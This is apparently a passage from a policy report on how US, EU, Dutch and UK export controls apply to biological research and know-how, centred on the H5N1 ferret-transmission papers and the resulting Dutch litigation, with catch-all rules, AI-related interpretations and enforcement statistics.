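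Officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama reaffirmed the directive. But in March 2012 the White House told agencies to review the life-science research they fund for seven types of worrying experiment with certain pathogens and toxins. If an agency finds one, it can agree with the researchers on changes to the experiment or on how to communicate the results, ask them to leave details out, classify the work, or stop funding it. The Congressional Research Service thought this policy might create significant exceptions to the rule of openness.

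More recently, according to Physics Today's *FYI science policy briefs* (2026), the House version of the annual defence bill included the SAFE Research Act, which would have banned federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities". The final law left the act out. Because the ban would have applied to funding, it could have left the freedom to publish intact while reducing the number of scientists with federally funded results to publish.

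### What the American exemption leaves out

A project can lose the American exemption without any change to its experiments. BIS gives the examples of two universities studying bacteria on the control list, one working on anthrax and the other on typhoid. The typhoid research does not need a licence, but the anthrax research may, solely because its sponsor has limited publication. If the universities swapped contracts, the typhoid research might need a licence instead.

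Whether the exemption applies depends partly on the research contract. It still applies if a sponsor reviews a draft for confidential information the sponsor supplied, or briefly delays a paper to protect a patent. It no longer applies if the sponsor can veto publication of the findings. A clause that only reminds the parties to obey export law does not affect the exemption.

A result's status can also change. If the researchers decide to keep it secret, it comes under the EAR from then on, and if they later drop the restriction, it becomes exempt again. In *How not to "run afowl" of deemed export regulations*, the BIS microbiologist Orr cites the H5N1 work and advises laboratories to consider, before they begin, whether a project might drift from published into unpublished research. That advice is worth taking, because the American professor John Roth went to prison for sharing controlled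 military research with foreign students.

The exemption also does not cover physical samples or any secret technology that a company lends to the researchers. A foreign doctoral student could therefore be free to read all of a project's results, while the university needed a licence to show her how her colleagues grew the virus.

This part of the rules can conflict with attempts to make biology safer. The Congressional Research Service points out that research loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. If a funder reserves the right to stop a dangerous paper, the laboratory's weekly meetings may therefore count as deemed exports. Section 734.8 now reduces this problem by restoring the exemption once the researchers have met the government's conditions and are free to publish. It also treats research as intended for publication if scientists voluntarily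 submit it for government review and release it in line with that review.

### How a flu paper came to need a licence

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely passes from person to person but often kills the people it infects. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013, though milder cases probably went uncounted. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two groups to study whether the virus could become more contagious in people. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin.

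In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study human flu because ferret airways resemble ours, so the result suggested that the virus might also spread between people. Kawaoka's group had independently produced a different virus that also spread between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*.

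The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. In March, after seeing revised papers and hearing a classified briefing, the board voted to reverse its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's.

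By then the Dutch government had decided that Fouchier's paper needed an export licence. The EU's control list included highly pathogenic bird flu, and sending related technology to a journal in the United States counted as an export. *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a paper to an international journal. The government probably chose export law because it had few alternatives. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, recalled that officials saw a licence as the only instrument available (van der Bruggen, 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*).

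Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. On 23 April 2012 three Dutch ministers convened international experts to discuss the risks and benefits of publication, the Dutch government (2012) later told parliament. Fouchier applied the next day, under protest. On 27 April Henk Bleker, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade, granted the licence without conditions. "Now we can move on," Fouchier said, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

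### The arguments in court

Erasmus wanted to establish that the paper had never needed a licence. The government rejected its formal objection in December 2012, and Erasmus went to court. Both sides accepted that the EU's list covered the virus and that entry 1E001 covered know-how related to it, so the dispute was over whether two exemptions applied.

Fouchier argued that the research was basic because his team wanted to understand the genetic principles that govern how flu spreads through the air. The ministry replied that even if the research had a fundamental overall aim, its individual stages had practical objectives. In September 2013 the District Court of North Holland, in Haarlem, ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists have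 no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

The ministry's stage-by-stage test would leave very little basic research in biology, because almost every experiment has a practical objective at some stage, even if it is only to keep a culture alive. The court's reasoning is better but still debatable. Fouchier's team made the virus to find out whether such a virus was possible, so the virus was a means to an answer, as a detector is for a physicist looking for a particle. But security officials were worried about the instructions for making the virus, and a court that considered only the team's curiosity would have ignored the reason for the control.

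Fouchier had also weakened his case by saying that the work would help with disease surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs, which are practical aims. In Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, Van der Bruggen called this "not so coherent". But the European test makes some incoherence hard to avoid. Scientists who do a dangerous experiment owe the public an explanation of its benefits, and the better that explanation is, the weaker their claim to be doing basic research. Enemark similarly notes that a scientist might call the same project applied to win a grant and basic to escape export controls.

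The other exemption covered information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that his methods had been in the scientific literature for years and that his team had only used public information systematically. The ministry answered that familiar methods can lead to new results, and that the journals' willingness to publish showed these results were new. The court agreed that the team's choices had produced something entirely new.

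This resembles the problem of the consultant's guide compiled from public sources, but the court had an easier case because Fouchier's results came from experiments, so nobody could have found them all in a library. But journals publish findings because they are new, so under the ministry's reading the public-domain exemption can hardly ever help a scientist submit a paper.

The court based both rulings on the view that it should read exemptions strictly, because the EU regulation's main purpose was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It accepted that licences could delay publication and limit access to sensitive findings, but gave security priority. Fouchier's side also complained that no other EU country would have demanded a licence for such a paper, but the court dismissed this as hypothetical.

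The Australia Group had agreed in 2002 to control intangible transfers, but the American virologist Andrew Pekosz told CIDRAP that export licences were meant for tangible things on a list, not for scientific manuscripts. Many scientists probably shared that outdated impression. Fouchier made the better criticism that the ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, a newer bird flu that had infected 135 people and killed 43, because H7N9 was not on the EU's list. Like the American list, the EU's defined dangerous bird flu partly by its effect on chickens, so it could leave out a virus that killed people.

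### An appeal without an answer

Fouchier appealed. The European Society for Virology wrote to the president of the European Commission, warning that licensing could delay the release of data that health authorities needed. The society estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens.

On 18 June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the district court's ruling on procedural grounds. According to Kanetake in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, the court held that Fouchier had suffered no damage and that the lower court should not have heard the claim. He had asked for a licence and received one, so he had nothing to gain from winning. The appeal judges did not decide whether his work was basic research.

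The Dutch government said the litigation had vindicated its approach, although the only judgment in its favour no longer stood. Van der Bruggen said in the interview that scientists and their lawyers generally still believed they had to ask for a licence. To get a ruling on what "basic" means, a scientist would have to be refused a licence or go to court before applying for one. Publishing without a licence would also test the rule, but few people would risk prison to do that.

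The courts also left it unclear which publications count as exports. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal should not formally need a licence, but foreigners could read it online within minutes. Charatsis adds that a journal editor may send a manuscript to reviewers in several countries, and it is unclear who would be responsible for those transfers. The Dutch government treated Fouchier as the exporter, the American journal as the destination and publication as the use. But the eventual recipients were all the readers of *Science*, and nobody could know how each would use the paper.

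### Enemark's third option

Enemark argues that the Dutch government had too few choices because it could only refuse the licence, which amounted to censorship, or allow full publication. Officials had no reliable estimates of the chance of an attack or a laboratory accident, or of the lives that better surveillance might save, and no common scale for comparing these risks and benefits. The chairman of the American advisory board questioned even the benefits, doubting that health authorities could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, however much they knew about it.

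Some writers would resolve such doubts by making scientists prove that publication is safe. Enemark considers this excessive, partly because pandemics end and governments can reduce their effects. That reason is weak, since the deaths are permanent. Enemark's stronger argument is that flu research can also save lives, so restricting it has dangers too. Enemark therefore favours proportionality, which means choosing the least intrusive measure that still gives some protection.

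Enemark proposes a permit for targeted export. A government would first let the author send the paper abroad for peer review only. If the reviewers approved the science but officials judged publication too risky, the author would list foreign scientists who needed the findings for public health, and the government would license the transfer to them. It would also send the findings and the list of recipients to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention. Fouchier estimated that he could have shared his results with more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts, a tiny fraction of *Science*'s readers.

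This has advantages over publishing a paper with the methods removed. The scientists who need the methods would get them, and other governments would have less reason to suspect secret weapons work. Countries that supply flu samples would be less likely to feel that rich countries were hiding what they had learned from the samples. Fewer laboratories would repeat the experiment, which would reduce the chance of an accident.

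Enemark admits that recipients could pass the findings on and that scientists would lose some of the career benefits of publishing. The plan to inform every member of the convention is more troubling, because membership is poor evidence of good intentions. The Soviet Union was a member while it ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Targeted permits would therefore protect better against terrorists and accidents than against a government that wanted a weapon.

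### The same paper under American rules

If Fouchier had worked in Wisconsin, he would almost certainly not have needed an export licence. This kind of bird flu was also on the American list, and instructions for making a modified virus could well have counted as development technology. But he intended to publish, and Charatsis found no sign that the researchers had accepted secrecy clauses and concludes that both H5N1 papers qualified as fundamental research. Kawaoka's case is close to a direct test, since he had the same funder and a similar result, and also submitted his paper to a foreign journal. *Nature* published it in May 2012 without any demand from the American export authorities.

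The American rules worked much less well while the advisory board wanted to share the details only with selected scientists. The lawyer Clif Burns argued in *Bird Flu Research Flies Into Export Laws, Crashes, Then Burns* (Export Law Blog, 2012) that limiting the research to people with a "need to know" would have taken it outside the exemption. Sharing the details with a flu specialist in Vietnam might then have needed a licence, even though publishing them worldwide would not. According to CIDRAP, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, told a congressman that officials had found serious legal and procedural obstacles to quickly setting up a system for such limited sharing.

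The Congressional Research Service reports that doubts about whether limited distribution was practical helped prompt the board's second review. The board also had new scientific and security information and did not say how much weight it gave each factor, so export law may have had little influence on the final vote. Still, the American rules favoured the widest possible release over a more careful one. Officials in Washington and The Hague both had to choose between secrecy and full publication. Dutch officials could refuse a licence, but the US health department had no power over the journals.

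### Openness and aim compared

The table applies the two tests to unpublished research on a listed virus, assuming the findings would otherwise count as controlled technology.

| Project | Openness (EAR) | Aim (Australia Group and EU) |
|---|---|---|
| A university wants to understand how the virus spreads and will publish | Free | Free in principle, but the Haarlem court might disagree |
| A university wants a cheaper way to grow the virus and will publish | Free | Controlled |
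| A company wants to understand how the virus spreads and will keep the results secret | Controlled | Free in principle |
| A company wants a cheaper way to grow the virus and will keep the results secret | Controlled | Controlled |
| A university will share its findings only with selected flu scientists | Controlled | Depends on the aim |

Openness is much easier to check than a researcher's aim. A compliance officer can usually establish whether research is open by reading the grant agreement, whereas three years of argument in the Netherlands produced no lasting answer about Fouchier's aim. Scientists also know their legal position before they start, provided they keep to their plan to publish. The American test is clearly better for telling people what they may do.

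This test is a poor guide to danger, however. Charatsis calls it a logical leap to treat commercial secrecy as a sign of risk, since companies keep many harmless methods secret and a university can make a dangerous discovery without wanting to hide it. The European test is no better. A virus is just as contagious when a scientist studies it out of curiosity, and much applied research, such as work on a diagnostic test, is widely useful but of little help to a weapon maker.

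An NIH review under the 2012 policy gives some idea of what a more direct test would find. The agency looked at 785 projects involving the pathogens and toxins that the policy covered and judged ten to be research of concern, seven of them on flu viruses. If Dutch research were similar, a licence requirement for all papers on listed pathogens would cover roughly 100 a year, of which perhaps one or two would be like Fouchier's. The comparison is rough, because it equates projects with papers and the lists differ, but it suggests that officials would spend nearly all their time on papers that posed no special danger.

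Both exemptions also apply late, when scientists already have a result and want to share it. Robin Fears and Volker ter Meulen belonged to a working group of European science academies that called export control "inappropriate and ineffective" as a way to block submissions to foreign journals. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* (Fears and ter Meulen, 2015) recommends that scientists, funders and ethics committees consider, from the first proposal onwards, how to handle sensitive findings. The Dutch academy of sciences had suggested a permanent board to advise scientists throughout a project. According to van der Bruggen, the government turned this down in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

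## Controls that depend on purpose instead of a list

Catch-all controls depend on what an export will be used for, so they cover many goods and much know-how that are not on the control lists. For example, an exporter may need a licence to supply a 15-litre fermenter, which is too small to be listed, if the customer is making a biological weapon. The same applies to advice on how to stop the fermenter foaming, which is too ordinary to be listed.

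The Australia Group's catch-all guideline covers unlisted items in two cases. If officials warn an exporter about an item, the exporter needs permission to send it. If the exporter knows that the item is intended for weapons, it must tell the officials, who decide whether to require a licence.

The no-undercut policy does not apply to refusals under a catch-all control. The guidelines only encourage participants to tell each other about those refusals. A buyer who is refused an unlisted pump by one participant can therefore try another, which has not promised to consult the first.

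### Section 744.4

The American catch-all for chemical and biological weapons is section 744.4 of the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that the item will help someone design, develop, produce, stockpile, operate or maintain such a weapon. The rule covers every destination, including close allies, and has no licence exceptions. Officials refuse the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapon.

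The agency can also notify a company that a particular sale needs a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. It can do this orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still apply if it knows about the weapon.

Until March 2021, the rule covered the "use" of a weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "use" as six activities together, so operating a weapon did not count on its own. The bureau's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) replaced "use" with the same six activities joined by "or", so any one of them is now enough.

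### What counts as knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "knowledge" in the EAR glossary as including "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. A 2004 proposal in the Federal Register would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced the words "high probability", but the glossary still has the old definition.

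*BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explains what this means for an exporter. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper purpose, recipient or destination. Examples include a buyer who is evasive about what a product is for, a customer who turns down routine training, and a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The exporter can normally take the customer's word unless there is a red flag, which it must investigate. If it finds no good explanation, it should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

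Exporters may not protect themselves by staying ignorant. A company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans is "self-blinding", which officials usually treat as making a violation worse. One employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

The guidance lists 29 red flags, many of them about advanced chips and none specific to biology. Biologists have to work out the equivalents themselves, such as a request from a self-described brewer to learn how to grow a pathogen.

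In guidance for banks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) adds that a single red flag can amount to knowledge, for example when a customer refuses to give details about the end users. But a bank cannot investigate every payment before it goes through. BIS expects banks to check names against certain lists, but otherwise mainly to review payments afterwards and to stop dealing with a customer if they cannot resolve a serious red flag. This is a sensible compromise for a business that handles huge numbers of small transactions, although a later review cannot stop the first bad one.

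### Rules about items and rules about people

Section 744.4 applies only to items subject to the EAR, regardless of who sends them. Section 744.6 applies to the conduct of "US persons", wherever they are and whatever items they use. For this purpose, US persons include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A Brazilian postdoc in Boston on a work visa is therefore a foreign person when a colleague shares controlled technology with her, but a US person under Section 744.6 when she gives advice.

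*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR, section 744.6) forbids US persons to "support", without a licence, the design, development, production, operation or upkeep of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Support includes shipping or helping to ship items that are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" such work. Before 2021, the rule covered an activity only if the person knew it would "directly assist" the work.

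"May assist or benefit" is extremely broad. It is more sensibly read as requiring that the person know of an actual weapons project that the work may help. BIS can hardly have meant to require licences for microbiology lectures just because the lecturer knows that a student may someday join a weapons programme. Even so, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the wording could deter people who test AI models for dangerous biological abilities.

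Suppose a foreign vaccine maker and a foreign laboratory both ask an adviser how to stop a fermenter from foaming, and the adviser knows that the laboratory is making biological weapons. The adviser could answer from a handbook or from an American company's unpublished notes, none of which are on a control list. The table shows how the two American rules apply if no sanctions or other rules do.

| Adviser and source | Vaccine maker | Known weapons programme | Reason for the second result |
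|---|---|---|---|
| American, using a handbook | Free | Licence | 744.6, because of who the adviser is |
| American, using the unpublished notes | Free | Licence | 744.4 and 744.6 |
| French adviser in Paris, using a handbook | Free | Outside both rules | Neither the adviser nor the information is covered |
| French adviser in Paris, using the unpublished notes | Free | Licence | 744.4, because the technology is American |
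| French adviser visiting Boston, using a handbook | Free | Licence | 744.6, because the adviser is in the United States |

In principle, officials would consider whether the advice contributed materially to the weapon, and an answer about foam might not. But the adviser needs the licence before answering even a trivial question.

### Help based only on published information

Published information is not subject to the EAR, so section 744.4 does not apply to an adviser who only passes it on, but section 744.6 very probably does if the adviser knows the client is working on a biological weapon. Its clause on services does not mention items or technology, so where the adviser found the answer makes no difference.

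The exclusions in section 744.6 also suggest that its general ban on supporting weapons applies even when the help draws on published information. In 2022 BIS used the section to restrict American help with advanced chips in China, and the current eCFR text excludes published information and fundamental research from those chip rules. The general ban has no such exclusion, though the drafters evidently knew how to write one. This is an inference from silence, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also concludes that the controls on US persons apply even when the underlying technology is published, open source or the result of fundamental research.

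A scientist who posts a method online for everyone performs no contract or service for a weapons programme, even if the programme's staff later read it. Counting an ordinary journal article as a "service" would stretch the word far beyond its usual meaning.

CSET argues that these controls create no problem of prior restraint because they restrict what people do, not the information they release. That argument works well for publication but is less convincing for advice, since an adviser may do nothing but speak. A better argument comes from a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups training and expert advice, even for peaceful purposes. The Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently of the groups. A ban on knowingly advising a weapons programme would probably survive for similar reasons, though no court appears to have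 ruled on such a challenge to section 744.6.

The consultant who compiles a guide from thirty public papers is in a clearer position under this rule. If the consultant knows that the client wants the guide for a weapon, there is no need to decide the hard question of whether the selection creates new controlled technology. Compiling the guide is then a service that needs a licence, and officials would refuse the licence if the guide made a material contribution to the weapon.

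### Technical assistance in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) harmonised member states' controls on technical assistance. It defines technical assistance much as the Australia Group does. Article 8 has the same two triggers as the Australia Group's control and, as Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force* explains, the same duty to notify the authorities of a known weapons purpose.

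Article 8 is narrower than section 744.6 in two ways. It exempts assistance that consists of passing on public-domain information or basic scientific research, so the French adviser with the handbook may be outside the European control as well as the American ones. It also covers, by default, only assistance with items on the EU's control list, although each member state may extend it to unlisted items.

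*List of potential situations triggering (or not) controls on technical assistance*, from ESU Uliège, a research unit at the University of Liège, works through six cases in which a European laboratory hosts a researcher from outside the EU and either is aware of a prohibited purpose or has received an official warning of one. The laboratory must notify the authorities or get a licence if it helps the visitor with a listed item, but it needs to do neither if the research is cutting-edge but unlisted, unless the extension to unlisted items applies. This is a strange result for a rule about weapons purposes, because a list is most likely to lack the newest techniques.

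The British control applies whether or not a technology is on a list. Article 19 of the UK Government's *Export Control Order 2008* forbids anyone without a licence to give a person or place abroad technical assistance with "anything" that the provider knows is for weapons of mass destruction, or that officials have told the provider may be. The legal definition of such purposes, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *End Use Controls*, includes the "detection" and "identification" of biological weapons. Read literally, this definition could cover helping a foreign health agency to build an anthrax detector, so officials have to separate defensive work from weapons work when they review the application.

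### Vetting students before they learn

These rules rely on university supervisors to notice a student's bad intentions, while Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme gives that job to the government. Since 2007, foreign students from many countries have needed a certificate from the Foreign Office before starting postgraduate work in sensitive fields, including parts of microbiology. The government extended the scheme to visiting and employed researchers in 2021. Citizens of the European Economic Area, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

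Applicants describe their planned research and list their education, jobs and publications. Officials then judge whether the knowledge could be used in a weapons programme. The certificate covers a particular course or project, so a student who changes topic may need a new one.

This suits the way people learn laboratory work. A doctoral student picks up skills over several years of conversation and practice, and nobody could license each exchange. Officials can also consult intelligence that a professor will never see. But they have to predict what someone will do years later, often from little more than a CV and a research plan. The exemptions also share the weakness of deemed-export rules, since a dangerous person may be a citizen of an exempt country.

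### Purposes compared with lists

A purpose test covers a new technique as soon as someone invents it. A DNA synthesizer that makes strands of 1,000 bases was not on the American list in August 2026, but an exporter who knew that the buyer wanted it for a weapon would still have needed a licence. Brockmann points out that list entries for emerging technologies are hard to write while their technical characteristics are changing rapidly. He recommends that the Australia Group explain the limits of lists and put more emphasis on other controls for intangible transfers.

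Purpose tests also burden honest users much less. In 2020, laboratories developing COVID-19 diagnostics had to worry about whether their methods were on a control list because of a virus's name. Under a pure purpose test, they could have ignored the question, because nobody suspected them of making weapons.

These controls are weak because exporters often lack evidence of a customer's purpose. In old guidance, the DTI, Britain's former trade department, told exporters that "very often you will not be in a position to know or suspect" a weapons use. Weapons programmes deliberately hide their purpose. The Soviet programme hid much of its work inside a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and a supplier who saw no red flags could have taken such a customer's word. The supplier would then legally give the same answer to the vaccine maker and the weapons programme in the table.

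Official warnings solve part of this problem, since a government's intelligence agencies may know things about a buyer that a supplier cannot. Warnings work best against a state programme that buys from a few specialised companies. They help little against a lone poisoner whom no agency has noticed, or when officials don't know which suppliers the buyer will approach.

Lists make up for some of this, because an exporter must apply for a licence to send a listed item even when the customer seems respectable. Officials can therefore examine deals that nobody had reason to report. Governments have good reason to keep both kinds of control, since a system with only purpose tests would lose that check and one with only lists would let a known weapons programme buy any unlisted item.

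### CSET's argument about AI

In an analysis from the GPT-4 era, CSET argued that existing catch-all controls already restrict some uses of AI for weapons. If a foreign company planned to send an American AI model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company it needed a licence and then refuse to grant it. An American who used any AI model, including a foreign one, to help develop a biological weapon would violate section 744.6.

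This is a sound reading of the rules, but in both examples either a person knows about the weapon or a government has warned someone. CSET accepts that the controls do not apply when someone develops AI without such knowledge or warning. The controls therefore do not cover most ordinary dealings between an AI company and its users, because the company rarely has good evidence of what a user intends. CSET also says the American rules do not cover foreigners abroad who use foreign technology.

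The last limit CSET identifies is that the controls don't cover activity entirely within the United States that involves no foreigners. Bloomfield and colleagues disagree and read section 744.6 as covering support for biological weapons inside the country too. The words "any country or destination worldwide" favour their reading. The dispute matters little in practice for someone who builds a weapon, since American criminal law already forbids that.

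BIS can relax the knowledge requirement under section 744.6 by announcing that a type of activity "could involve" support for weapons and therefore needs a licence. It did this for chips, where some of the rules apply regardless of how the customer will use the equipment. The August 2026 text contains no such announcement for biology. To write one, BIS would have to describe the restricted help precisely enough for an adviser to recognise it, which would bring back the difficulties of writing a list.

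## What enforcement and audits show

The US government publishes many figures on export licences and penalties, but few separate knowledge from goods and almost none concern biology. American authorities have punished scientists and universities for sending biological material abroad without a licence, and they imprisoned a professor for sharing military technical data with his students. In published cases, they do not appear to have punished anyone solely for releasing biological know-how.

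### What the licence figures count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 licence applications of all kinds in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. It approved 85%, refused 2% and returned 13% without acting on them. The average application took 38 days. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* puts the total for calendar year 2025 at about 30,500 and the average time at 62 days.

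Neither total shows how many applications were for deemed exports, and the 2025 report has no breakdown by field. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published separate statistics on deemed exports, but the series on its website in April 2024 stopped at 2022. The annual totals therefore cannot show how many laboratories applied to teach a foreign colleague a method for growing a listed pathogen, or how long they waited. The closest figure for biology is the roughly 1,000 applications that BIS approved in 2021 for Australia Group countries, which does not separate know-how from physical items.

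People have drawn opposite conclusions from the approval rates. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* describes how critics of the Biden administration used them as evidence of laxity. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that BIS had approved more than $23 billion of licences for blacklisted Chinese companies and denied only 8%. But the dollar values are exporters' own estimates, and companies often use only part of a licence. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that some approved applications related to Huawei, a blacklisted technology company, were for exercise equipment and office furniture. Approval rates also leave out companies that didn't apply because they expected a refusal.

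A change of policy can change the licence approval rate even if the customers stay the same. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, its main blacklist. BIS granted 16 such licences in the last three quarters of 2025.

Exporters who were unsure whether they needed a licence could ask BIS to classify their item. In fiscal 2023, BIS took 201 days on average to answer these requests, more than five times as long as it took to process a licence application. Almost a third of the requests concerned encryption, so the average may not be typical of biology. Still, a laboratory asking BIS about an unpublished method had little reason to expect a quick answer.

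### Audits of universities and of BIS

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed export compliance at nine universities. It compared their policies and practices with eight elements that the State and Commerce departments recommend for a compliance programme. The universities did worse on risk assessment, training, internal audits and compliance manuals than on the other elements, such as record-keeping. University officials told the GAO that government guidance did not adequately address problems specific to universities, such as deciding what counts as fundamental research.

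Findings from nine universities cannot be generalised to the whole country, and a review of compliance programmes cannot establish whether anyone released controlled technology. A careless professor may release it even at a university with an excellent compliance manual, while a university with no manual may have none to release because it publishes all its research.

The Commerce Department's inspector general also audited the licensing officials, reviewing 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for exports to China between October 2017 and September 2022. None of the 76 approvals broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Even if the sample was random, finding no errors in 76 cases is compatible with an error rate of almost 4%, or nearly 700 licences.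 The auditors were also checking whether officials had followed the regulations, not whether the technology reached a weapons programme.

The inspector general was more worried about releases that needed no licence. When BIS restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, it exempted certain deemed exports, so American companies could share some of that technology with Chinese nationals in the United States. The Commerce Department OIG's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that this could pose a significant risk of unauthorised releases to China's military. Licence statistics would not show such releases, because nobody had to apply for a licence.

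GAO has also audited BIS's staffing. BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but GAO still recommended long-term workforce planning. It also recommended that BIS give the other departments that review licences all the relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions. The Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, agreed with the recommendations.

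### Four university cases

The best-known university cases differ in what the defendants transferred.

| Case | Knowledge or material | What went to foreigners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Roth, University of Tennessee | Knowledge | Technical data on military drones | Four years in prison |
| Thomas Butler, Texas Tech University | Material | Plague bacteria | Two years in prison, mostly for other offences |
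| Princeton University, 2021 | Material | Strains of animal pathogens | $54,000 penalty |
| Indiana University, 2024 | Material | Fruit flies carrying part of a ricin gene | No fine |

Roth, a professor of electrical engineering, worked on an Air Force project that used electrically charged gas to control the flow of air over drones. He gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to the project's technical data and took project documents on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008 of violating the Arms Export Control Act, the law that authorizes the ITAR.

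On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he knew the data were on the US Munitions List. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in 2011, holding that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal. The evidence of that was unusually strong because the university's export control officer had warned him. Prosecutors could also show the jury a military contract and written reports, and would have had a much harder case against a professor who had shared information only in conversation.

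Butler, a plague researcher, told his university in January 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, which set off a large FBI investigation. The jury convicted him on 47 of 69 counts, but most of the convictions concerned payments from drug companies for clinical trials. The export convictions arose from a single parcel of plague samples, which he labelled as laboratory materials and sent without a licence to Tanzania, where he had originally collected them. His prison sentence is therefore poor evidence of how courts would treat an unlicensed biological export by itself.

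Princeton reported itself to BIS for 37 unlicensed exports to foreign research institutions. Indiana's case involved 42 exports from a collection that supplies fruit flies to laboratories around the world. Some of its flies carry a gene for one half of the ricin toxin, which researchers use to kill selected cells in the insect. American controls cover genetically modified organisms that contain such genes, but these flies are a very unlikely weapon. BIS did not allege in either settlement that a recipient was working on a weapon.

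Both universities broke rules that a shipping office could have applied by checking each parcel against the control list, and both could use shipping records to count their violations afterwards. A university that wanted to disclose every time a researcher had explained a controlled method would have no comparable records to search.

### The missing cases about biological know-how

BIS investigations led to the convictions of 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025. Two of those convictions involved sending "toxins and chemicals" to China. One defendant received 18 months in prison, and the other received five years' probation.

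The same records include cases about knowledge. One defendant received 15 months for many offences, including passing data related to Air Force technology to a foreign national. Another went to prison for possessing trade secrets, in a case that involved exporting technology to China. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, accepted a civil penalty of about $95 million for supplying hardware, software and design technology to a blacklisted Chinese university. No listed case concerns biological know-how, though the court sealed two of that year's sentencings.

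This gap has several possible explanations. Most academic biologists publish their results or intend to, so the American exemptions may leave few violations to punish. Scientists may also obey the rules, or apply for a licence when they are unsure. And minor cases can end without publicity. BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025, and its annual report does not describe their contents.

Violations may also go undetected. BIS carried out 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and users that year, nearly all of them after the goods had arrived. An inspector can check whether a fermenter is still at a factory, but not what a visiting scientist remembers. Even when prosecutors find that someone illegally explained a technology, they may still prefer to bring charges over the parcel sent with the explanation, because that offense is easier to prove.

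The lack of penalties is therefore weak evidence about how often people share controlled biology illegally, since we would expect it whether violations were common or rare. Controls can also have an effect without penalties. The Dutch government fined nobody in the H5N1 affair, but it got Ron Fouchier to apply for a licence by threatening him with prison. Still, biologists have no published penalties to help them learn what help they can lawfully give. They have to rely on definitions and on guidance, some of which contains mistakes.

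### Delay, caution and excluded staff

Exporters and officials disagree about how long licences take. BIS points out that its 62-day average for 2025 is well under the 90-day legal benchmark, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its reviews. Members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) wrote to BIS in July 2026 that it had slowed approvals "to a trickle" and was reportedly holding some routine applications indefinitely. They also wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly a fifth of its staff.

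Exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, 56% of respondents reported average review times of more than 180 days. The US-China Business Council (2026), which has an interest in faster approvals, found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies it surveyed thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines.

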